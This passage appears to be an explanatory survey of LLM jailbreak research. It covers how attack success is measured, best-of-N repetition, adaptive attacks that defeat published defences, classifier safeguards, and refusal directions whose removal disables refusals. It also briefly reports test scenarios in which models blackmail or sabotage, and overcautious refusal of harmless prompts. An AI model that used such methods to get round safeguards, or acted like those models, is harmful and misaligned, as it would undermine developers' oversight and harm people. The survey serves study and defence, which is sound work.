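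Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge. Even the cut-off for success can change the measured rate a great deal. With one judge that scores from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

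### Whether the answer is any good

A judge can tell that an answer is detailed and confident without knowing whether it is right. Checking a recipe for a weapon takes an expert, and there is usually no uncensored version of the model whose answer could be used for comparison. So researchers have mostly used questions with known answers to measure how jailbreaks affect accuracy.

Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to a model with its safety training removed, so any change in the quality of its answers had to come from the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks best at making other models comply tended to produce worse answers. The same pattern appeared when they wrapped ordinary exam questions in jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o.

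Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, turned this into a measurement. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. If $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $A_J$ is its accuracy on the questions that the jailbreak got it to answer, the jailbreak tax is

$$\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0}$$

Llama-3.1-70B normally solves 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. An attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request cut that by 91%, to less than 10%, but filling the prompt with examples barely lowered accuracy. Across the eight attacks, how often an attack worked had no clear relation to how much it lowered accuracy, so attack success rate can't be used to measure usefulness.

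The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models lose less accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues found similar losses in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, the Anthropic study of 28 jailbreaks, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. I suspect the choice of attacks explains much of the difference. Most of Anthropic's jailbreaks used ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding. A stronger model has no such advantage when an attack garbles the question while rewriting it.

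The Anthropic researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Performance fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning: the average loss was 21.8% on a set of hard science questions and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts about biology. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40%. But one automated attack designed to get past Anthropic's filters lowered Opus 4.6's performance on the question sets by only 2%. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making frontier models much less capable. That seems right, since an attacker can choose the jailbreak that lowers performance the least.

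### What repetition does

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. The same model can therefore look nearly safe when tested with one attempt per request and very unsafe when tested with hundreds.

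Real requests are not equally hard, however. Suppose half the requests in a test succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but after 300 attempts at each, the attacker has succeeded on almost all of the first half and none of the second, so the success rate is about 50% instead of 95%. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this in data on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. Individual requests followed the formula, but for most of the models the average over 159 requests rose much more slowly because some requests were very hard.

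Their explanation needs only a little calculus. For small $p$, the chance that a request survives $K$ attempts is close to $e^{-pK}$. If the density of requests with success probability $p$ is about $Cp^{b-1}$ near zero, the share that survives is roughly

$$\int_0^\infty C p^{\,b-1} e^{-pK}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,K^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant here. This is a power law. If $b$ is 0.4, doubling the number of attempts removes only about a quarter of the requests that are still unbroken. Llama 3 was an exception, because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no extremely hard ones to slow the average down.

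Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The third column below shows what the success rate would be at 1,000 attempts if every request were equally hard, which I calculated with the simple formula from the measured rate at 200.

| Attack | Measured, 200 attempts | Equal difficulty, 1,000 attempts | Measured, 1,000 attempts |
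|---|---|---|---|
| Added text written by a trained model | 66.9% | 99.6% | 75.2% |
| Random changes to letters | 83.3% | 99.99% | 92.6% |
| Rewriting by a trained model | 98.8% | 100% | 99.97% |

With one attempt, the added text succeeded more often than the random changes, but by 15 attempts the random changes did better. A ranking of attacks therefore can't be interpreted without the number of attempts. Three other combinations of attack, model and judge needed between 223 and 484 attempts per request to reach a 95% success rate.

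Researchers still dispute the exact shape of the curve. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured up to 10,000 attempts on small open models and argues that the curve doesn't follow a clean power law, because the exponent changes as the number of attempts grows. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes some requests that worked on nearly every attempt and many others that never worked in 100. If some requests can't succeed, the curve will level off below 100%. But 100 failures don't prove that a request can't succeed, since one with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has about a 90% chance of failing all 100.

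Attempts are not independent either. Biroli separates the variation between prompt wordings from the variation between answers to the same wording. Ten answers to one hopeless wording will all fail, so sampling one wording ten times is less useful than trying ten different wordings. An attacker who reads each reply before writing the next prompt can exceed the success rate given by the formula, because later attempts can improve on earlier ones.

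Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of useless answers, a hundred useless answers to the same request have a 63% chance of producing an apparent success. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 requests to Llama-2-7B a hundred times each, without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three judges had found any successes. With a hundred, the share of requests with at least one apparent success was 100% by phrase matching, 80% by the trained classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. An informal reading by one of the researchers put the share at about 42%. Repetition therefore exposed real failures, but more than half of the successes found by phrase matching were probably spurious.

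### Automated search and adaptive attacks

Testers can generate hundreds of prompts automatically. A program can change a prompt piece by piece, keeping the changes that make a harmful answer more likely. A second language model can rewrite the request in response to each refusal. Researchers can also train the attacker with reinforcement learning, as Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) did against small open models in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*.

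These methods matter most for testing defences. It's easy to block a fixed list of old attacks, and a developer who tests a defence only on such a list learns very little about what a new attacker could do. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

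Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. One adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, and attacks on it succeeded 98% of the time. The other, Circuit Breakers, trains the model against existing attacks, and the researchers broke it on every HarmBench request they tried. The remaining ten target prompt injection. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four detectors they tested, let through 71% of attacks. The evidence is broader for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, but I see no reason to trust a jailbreak defence that has been tested only on old prompts.

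People were better than programs at finding attacks. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. A defence that survives automated testing may therefore still fail against skilled people.

### Attackers with limited attempts

A company that runs a closed model could reply that these tests overstate the practical risk, because it can monitor accounts and close those that make repeated harmful requests. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the company closes the account after ten, the attacker succeeds less than 10% of the time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately don't account for such limits. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and ask whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break.

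This is a fair objection to reading a 95% success rate as the chance that an ordinary user will get a harmful answer, but it's a much weaker defence against determined attackers. Thirty accounts with ten attempts each bring the chance back to 95%, unless the company can link them. Monitoring also has to detect the attempts, and a disguise that gets a prompt past the model may also get it past the monitor. An attacker can practise on an open-weight model, where nobody is watching, and then try the prompts that worked on the closed one. Once somebody finds a prompt that works on many requests, others can use it without repeating the search.

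Monitoring can make attacks slower and more expensive, but its value depends on how many attempts it allows before the company reacts. A success rate measured on the model alone doesn't measure this. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate at each number of attempts instead of a single figure. A company could then compare those rates with the number of attempts its monitoring allows.

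## Safeguards added to RLHF, and how current models hold up

Preference training leaves gaps that attackers can find, so developers have changed how they train models and added separate safeguards around them. The newer training methods are meant to make refusal depend less on how a user words a request. Developers use the separate safeguards because some disguised requests will still get past the model.

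### Reasoning about a written policy

In RLHF, a model learns a company's policy only indirectly, from the scores its answers get. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which safe completion builds on, trains the model to reason about the written policy before it answers. In its *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, recommends this training for handling conflicts between instructions, such as a user trying to cancel the developer's rules.

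It is hard to tell how much protection policy reasoning gives by itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that some companies' safeguards improved after they adopted deliberative alignment and other measures, but companies also added classifiers and worked harder at finding and fixing jailbreaks. Cisco's test of 15 models includes a cleaner comparison. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 45 percentage points less often against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was on, with the rest of the test unchanged. But that result concerns reasoning in general, and the model may not have been reasoning about any written policy.

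### The same answer to a plain and a disguised request

A model that refuses a plainly worded request will often answer the same request when it is disguised. Consistency training uses the model's refusal of the plain request as the target for the disguised version, so nobody has to write a new answer. In the older form, researchers record the model's responses to plain requests once, then fine-tune it to give the same responses to the disguised ones. Han and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to memorise particular wordings and sometimes lost other abilities, so they had the model learn from answers it writes during training.

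Their method uses two copies of one model. The teacher copy never changes, and it reads the plain request $x$. The student copy reads the disguised request $\tilde x$ and writes an answer $y$. For each token of that answer, the researchers compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to it:

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training changes the student's weights $\theta$ to make these differences smaller. Their sum over an answer, averaged over the student's answers, is the KL divergence between the student's answers to the disguised request and the teacher's answers to the plain one. RLHF also uses this divergence to keep a model close to its starting point. Here the starting model reads the plain request instead of the disguised one, so the student has to refuse the disguised request to stay close to it.

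The model in the earlier worked example refuses a plain request 97% of the time and its disguised version 52% of the time. A compliant answer is therefore 16 times as likely from the student as from the teacher (48% against 3%), which gives it a penalty of $\log 16$, or about 2.8. A refusal gets $-0.6$. Training makes compliance rarer until the student also refuses 97% of the time. The student can't do better than the teacher, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help if the model misbehaves on the plain prompt too.

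They trained three open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, on 100 HarmBench requests paired with jailbroken versions, and tested them on 100 others. Ready-made jailbreaks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time before training and at most 1% afterwards. The older method did nearly as well on this test. They then ran an adaptive attack, using reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each defended model. Attackers trained this way succeeded 97% of the time on average against the undefended models. The older training reduced their success rate to 12% on Qwen3-4B and 4% on Qwen3-8B, and the new training reduced it to 0% and 1%.

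The size of the advantage is uncertain because the older method stopped 87% of adaptive attacks on average according to the paper's abstract, but about 95% according to its results section. The new method's advantage in usefulness is clearer. On gpt-oss-20b, both methods stopped nearly all attacks, but the new one preserved much more of the model's accuracy on three tests of general ability, where the older one cut it to single digits.

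One trained attacker with 7 billion parameters almost never succeeded against the models, but this doesn't show how they would fare against skilled people. Han and colleagues also didn't compare their method with RLHF or DPO. The method doesn't settle which framings a model should ignore. In one example they count as a success, the trained model declines to write a film scene in which a scammer deceives a victim, but a real screenwriter could want the same scene.

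### Harmlessness training that never mentions harm

Safety data usually pair harmful requests with refusals, and a model may learn to recognise those requests without learning much about new ones. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses no harmful requests and instead trains models on 66 statements of the kind found in personality questionnaires, such as "I choose words with care". The model learns to agree with 45 of them, which express conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, and to disagree with the other 21, which express traits such as malice and sycophancy. Like Wolf and colleagues' theorem, the method is based on a picture of a model as a mixture of characters. If training strengthens a well-behaved character, the model should also behave well in situations that the training data didn't cover.

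A model could easily learn to agree with a few dozen statements without changing in any other way. Le and colleagues therefore used latent adversarial training, which looks for a limited change $\delta$ to the model's internal activations that makes the wrong reply as likely as possible, and then trains the model to give the right reply in spite of it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_j \max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_j)+\delta,\; y_j\big)$$

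Here $f_\theta(x_j)$ is the activations on statement $x_j$, $y_j$ is the right reply, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on that reply. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training for two of Meta's older models.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B, before | After | Llama 2 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Computer-optimised text | 27% | 0% | 40% | 34% |
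| Rewriting by a second model | 25% | 3% | 15% | 11% |
| Rewriting with a branching search | 26% | 6% | 21% | 20% |

Llama 3 improved strikingly for so little data, but Llama 2 barely improved. The content of the statements seems to matter, because when Le and colleagues reversed which replies counted as right, the branching attack on Llama 3 succeeded 38% of the time, more often than against the original model.

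However, much of the improvement may come from general caution. The trained model refused 97.3% of a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful. Le and colleagues present it as better calibrated than a model trained with a standard latent adversarial method, which refused 99.6%, but both rates are far too high. The trained Llama 3 model still answered 99% of HarmBench's ordinary harmless prompts, so it seems to have learned to avoid alarming subjects, which a developer could achieve more simply.

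### Teaching a model the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), part of the Anthropic research on agentic misalignment mentioned earlier, examines what makes good behaviour carry over to new situations. The researchers placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. These scenarios test for unprompted misconduct rather than resistance to jailbreaks, but the researchers trace the failures to a familiar gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of ordinary chats, which had been enough for a chatbot. They think that when the model used tools and acted by itself, it fell back on what pre-training had taught it about how AIs behave in stories.

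The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faces a similar dilemma and behaves well. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethics, and removed those instructions before training. In the new examples, the assistant made the same good choices but also explained them, and training on these reduced misconduct to about 3%. Selecting examples with Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked worse than using a language model as judge. The researchers believe the preference model was a poor guide to good behaviour in such situations.

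In the most efficient training data, which looked quite different from the test, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit its constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

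In December 2026, however, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly. The two positions are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found both good and poor generalization. The training examples that most resembled their test did little for behaviour elsewhere. It is unclear whether teaching reasons would also help against jailbreaks. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly on a narrow weakness, such as one specific jailbreak.

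### Classifiers around the model

A classifier is a separate program that checks a conversation and can stop it, regardless of what the main model would write. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are trained to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their training starts with a constitution, separate from the one that describes Claude's character, that defines which kinds of content to block and which to allow. Language models use this document to generate a very large number of example requests and answers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers also add altered versions of the examples to make the classifiers harder to evade, and large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, the company can change the document and generate new data without retraining the main model.

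The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another that checked the answer as the model wrote it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to use widely. Because dangerous requests are rare, even a low refusal rate can stop many harmless exchanges for each dangerous one. Suppose that one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon and that the classifier catches every one. At a refusal rate of 0.38%, it would also stop 379 harmless exchanges for each dangerous one. At 0.05%, the rate of Anthropic's newer system, it would stop 49.

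In the 2025 system, the classifier reading the answer couldn't see the prompt, so an attacker could have the model disguise its answer in a way that made sense only to someone who had read the request. Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. To test it, they asked red-teamers to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

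| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The first two rows alone are little evidence of improvement. If the queries were independent, a system as weak as the first would still show two or fewer vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries about a fifth of the time. The third test was larger and had the same low rate, which makes a real improvement more likely, although the researchers had changed the questions and the payments.

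Reading everything twice is expensive, and the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair. The two-stage version has a small classifier read all the traffic and pass on about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier costs about a third as much per exchange, so the average cost, measured in runs of the larger classifier, is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

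The small one accounts for 77% of this total, so it was the obvious place to save more. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses activations that the main model has already computed while writing the answer. If $\psi_t$ is the list of those activations at token $t$, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the reward model and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. During training, the researchers average the value inside $\sigma$ over a run of neighbouring tokens, because otherwise a single odd token could make a harmless answer look dangerous. In the final system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. This system costs less than a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier. In a trial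 on real traffic it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, and in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming nobody found an attack that answered all eight questions as fully as an unguarded model.

Specialists working outside the payment programme still found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage classifier, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. A classifier protects only against the kinds of content it was trained to block, so if it targets weapons, preventing fraud or hostile language is left to the model's own training.

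AISI mentions that companies can also detect and ban malicious users, and pay outsiders to report new jailbreaks so that the company can fix them. Bans could help because finding a vulnerability can take many queries. Anthropic's red-teamers sent an average of about 53,000 queries for each high-risk vulnerability in the oldest system, and about 114,000 in the two-stage one. A company could easily notice a customer who asked about weapons that often, unless the queries came from many accounts.

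FAR.AI recommends monitoring the model's written reasoning as well. A user may be able to make the model encode its answer, but the company can keep the reasoning hidden and doesn't have to train the model to follow users' style instructions there. The monitor may therefore be able to read the model's plan in plain language.

### What current tests find

Outside testers of commercial models can evaluate only the whole system. They see the model's reply, but a refusal may come from its training or from a classifier, so they can't attribute a good result to RLHF alone. Anthropic's evidence suggests that classifiers can account for much of such a result. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers protecting two different Claude models, and considered this fair because earlier work had found that a system's strength depends mostly on the strength of its classifier.

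For its July 2026 leaderboard, FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote a program to combine them. It tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. Combinations that did well on small samples went on to a full set of 72 requests in each of five areas, covering weapons and cyberattacks. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

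| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that the two strongest models held only against the attacks in the test. Finding no successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, hundreds of thousands could still work. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Its automatic judges missed about 24% of the successes that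 human reviewers found, so the counts for the weaker models may be too low.

How well a model holds up depends on the type of attack. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either. But The Decoder reports that in an earlier test, AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards between the tests, which may explain part of the difference. Cisco found that single prompts succeeded less than 3% of the time on both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but attacks over several messages succeeded 24.7% and 11.2% of the time, respectively.

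Company rankings can change quickly. In August 2026, F5 Labs (2026), a security company's research group, also ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its index. But xAI's newer Grok 4.7 High ranks third in a later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, so the July results are probably out of date for xAI.

By December 2025, AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In the best cases, though, jailbreaking had become much harder. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Companies had invested less in safeguards outside biology, and progress there was slower. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, puts the time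 at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

AISI also found that models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$). It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. This makes it unlikely that models will become safe just by becoming more capable. AISI thinks strong safeguards on the leading systems are worth having even if they eventually fail, because they give society time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

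Open-weight models show more clearly what training achieves by itself, because anyone who runs them can leave out the filters. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the strongest such models at the time, through the company's own service. The model refused every plain request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Three kinds of attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area, and the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The most successful attack took about 15 minutes, because someone had already published it for an earlier DeepSeek model and it worked unchanged. DeepSeek can add filters to its own service but can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

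## The neurons and directions that carry refusal

Anyone with a model's weights can record what happens inside it when it refuses. Researchers have used this access to look for what produces refusals, first for a direction in the residual stream and then for sets of neurons. They still disagree about whether they have found the mechanism of refusal or only some of the many combinations of components that can produce it.

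### A direction in the residual stream

We can treat the residual stream at each token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in this space, with the point lying further along a direction when the property is stronger. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. They compared the average activation on harmful instructions with the average on harmless ones, and found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

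Removing the direction from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it while the models read harmless requests made them refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly affected general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

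The effect varied by model and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Without a system prompt, the altered Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9% of HarmBench requests. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it complied with only 22.6%. The figures for Llama-2-70B were 62.9% and 4.4%, while Qwen 7B's compliance rate hardly changed. Llama-2 could evidently still withhold harmful answers without the direction when its system prompt included safety guidelines.

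Arditi and colleagues also examined one jailbreak, a piece of computer-optimised text that made a small Qwen model answer harmful requests. Adding the text to a harmful request reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction also shifted their attention from the request to the added text. This suggests how such an attack could work, but the evidence comes from one model and one piece of text.

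It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes a study by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. In that study, a model could still represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak stopped it from refusing. We would expect this from jailbreaks based on competing objectives. If a jailbreak works by disguising the request, through mismatched generalization, the harmfulness signal should be weak.

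### Several related directions

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. They found whole cones of them. A cone contains every direction $r$ that comes from mixing a few perpendicular directions $b_i$ in non-negative amounts:

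$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Cones with up to five dimensions controlled refusal in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models tested, although some directions in the larger cones had little effect.

Two perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later layers may combine them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular one also weakened in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that could each be removed without changing the others in any layer, and again found several that controlled refusal. In a small Gemma model, removing four of these together suppressed refusal more than removing the direction found by comparing averages.

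An optimiser may find directions that the model never normally uses. To check this, the researchers optimised text to suppress one of the independent directions when added to a harmful request. The text suppressed the direction, and the model gave harmful answers 36% of the time. Input can therefore affect the direction, though this doesn't show that ordinary refusals depend on it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models tend to decline, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. Each set gave a different direction, and the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But adding any of these directions had almost the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more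 often. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased its refusal.

Removing the direction for harmful content revealed more of a difference. Refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible ones. The original direction controls refusal effectively, but it doesn't account for every kind of refusal.

### How neurons add up to a direction

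If $\hat r$ is a refusal direction of length one, the amount that the neurons of a feed-forward block add along it is

$$\hat r^\top W_2\,a = \sum_u a_u\,(\hat r^\top w_u)$$

Neuron $u$ contributes its activation $a_u$ times the component of its direction $w_u$ along $\hat r$. A few large contributions can add up to the same total as thousands of small ones, so a single refusal direction doesn't imply a small set of refusal neurons. Different sets of neurons could also produce the same push towards refusal.

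*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) defines safety neurons as those that write most strongly along the refusal direction. It also points out that a feed-forward neuron works on one token position at a time, so it can't compare different words of a request to identify which part is harmful. The neuron can only transform or strengthen information already in the residual stream at its position, including what attention has brought from other positions.

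### Neurons that change during safety training

A different way to find safety neurons is to compare a model before and after safety training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, which later appeared as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. They first fine-tuned each base model on ordinary conversations, then trained it with DPO on the harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. Their training method only rescaled neuron activations and didn't change any neuron's incoming or outgoing weights. Each neuron therefore had the same role in both versions, so they could compare its activations directly.

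The researchers had the model write answers before DPO, ran both versions on the same text, and recorded every neuron's activation at each of the $T$ answer tokens. They ranked the neurons by the typical size of the change:

$$S_u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_u^{\text{before}}(t)-a_u^{\text{after}}(t)\big)^2}$$

A large change could be a side effect of training, so they tested the neurons by activation patching. For each token of a new answer, they ran the DPO model on the text so far, copied its values for the chosen neurons into the earlier model, and let the earlier model choose the token.

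Chen and colleagues patched the 20,000 highest-ranked neurons, which made up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. A separate model scored the answers for harm, and lower scores mean safer answers. The table shows the scores on two sets of harmful prompts, and its last column is calculated from those scores.

| Model and test | Before DPO | Patched | After DPO | Share of improvement reproduced |
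|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Llama-2, HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral, BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Mistral, HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
| Gemma, BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

The paper reports that patching about 5% of neurons restores over 90% of safety performance. That figure seems to be the patched model's score on BeaverTails divided by the DPO model's score. As a share of the improvement from DPO, the result is less uniform but still large. The improvement depended on which neurons the researchers patched. Patching the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no effect, and patching sets of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking had much less effect than patching the top-ranked ones.

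Patching made the original base models safer too. Llama's BeaverTails score fell from 2.2 to −7.2, closing about two thirds of the gap to the DPO model's score. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training uses neurons already present in the base model. But their training method could only rescale existing neurons, so it could hardly have produced any other result. Full fine-tuning might also change what the neurons respond to or what they write to the residual stream.

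The top-ranked neurons have no obvious connection with safety. When the researchers looked up which words and symbols each one promotes, they found food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets. They say they have identified which neurons affect safety but not how those neurons do so.

### Shared neurons and the alignment tax

Safety training can make a model less helpful, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues trained further versions of their models on helpfulness comparisons and found that the neurons most affected by this training overlapped heavily with the safety neurons, with about 15,000 in both sets. Neurons for reasoning overlapped much less with either set.

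The researchers then swapped the shared neurons' activations between the safety-trained and helpfulness-trained models. In Llama, putting the helpfulness activations into the safety-trained model raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 but also raised its harm score by 9.7. Putting the safety activations into the helpfulness-trained model lowered its harm score by 12.9 and its helpfulness score by 3.5. Scores for Mistral and Gemma changed in the same directions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness require different activations from the same neurons.

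This is good evidence that the two kinds of training act on shared parts of the model, but the test makes the conflict look larger than it is. The researchers measured both helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, which contains many harmful questions, and on those the two goals conflict anyway. To explain why a safety-trained model is worse at harmless tasks, they would also have to measure helpfulness on harmless tasks.

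### A refusal circuit before safety training

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, so the parts that produce refusals may exist before any safety training. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for these parts in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The first two are base models, but the Mistral model is instruction-tuned, which weakens the claim that all three results concern models with only pre-training.

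Yu and colleagues looked for a refusal circuit, a small set of components that can produce refusals without the rest of the feed-forward blocks. They counted each row of the three matrices in a feed-forward block as a neuron, which is broader than the usual definition. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a mask to divide the neurons into two groups, rather than ranking neurons one by one. The search rewarded divisions in which the first group was small and could produce refusals alone, while the remaining neurons alone could produce harmful answers. The circuits it found contained under 1% of the neurons, and the one in Llama had 10,376.

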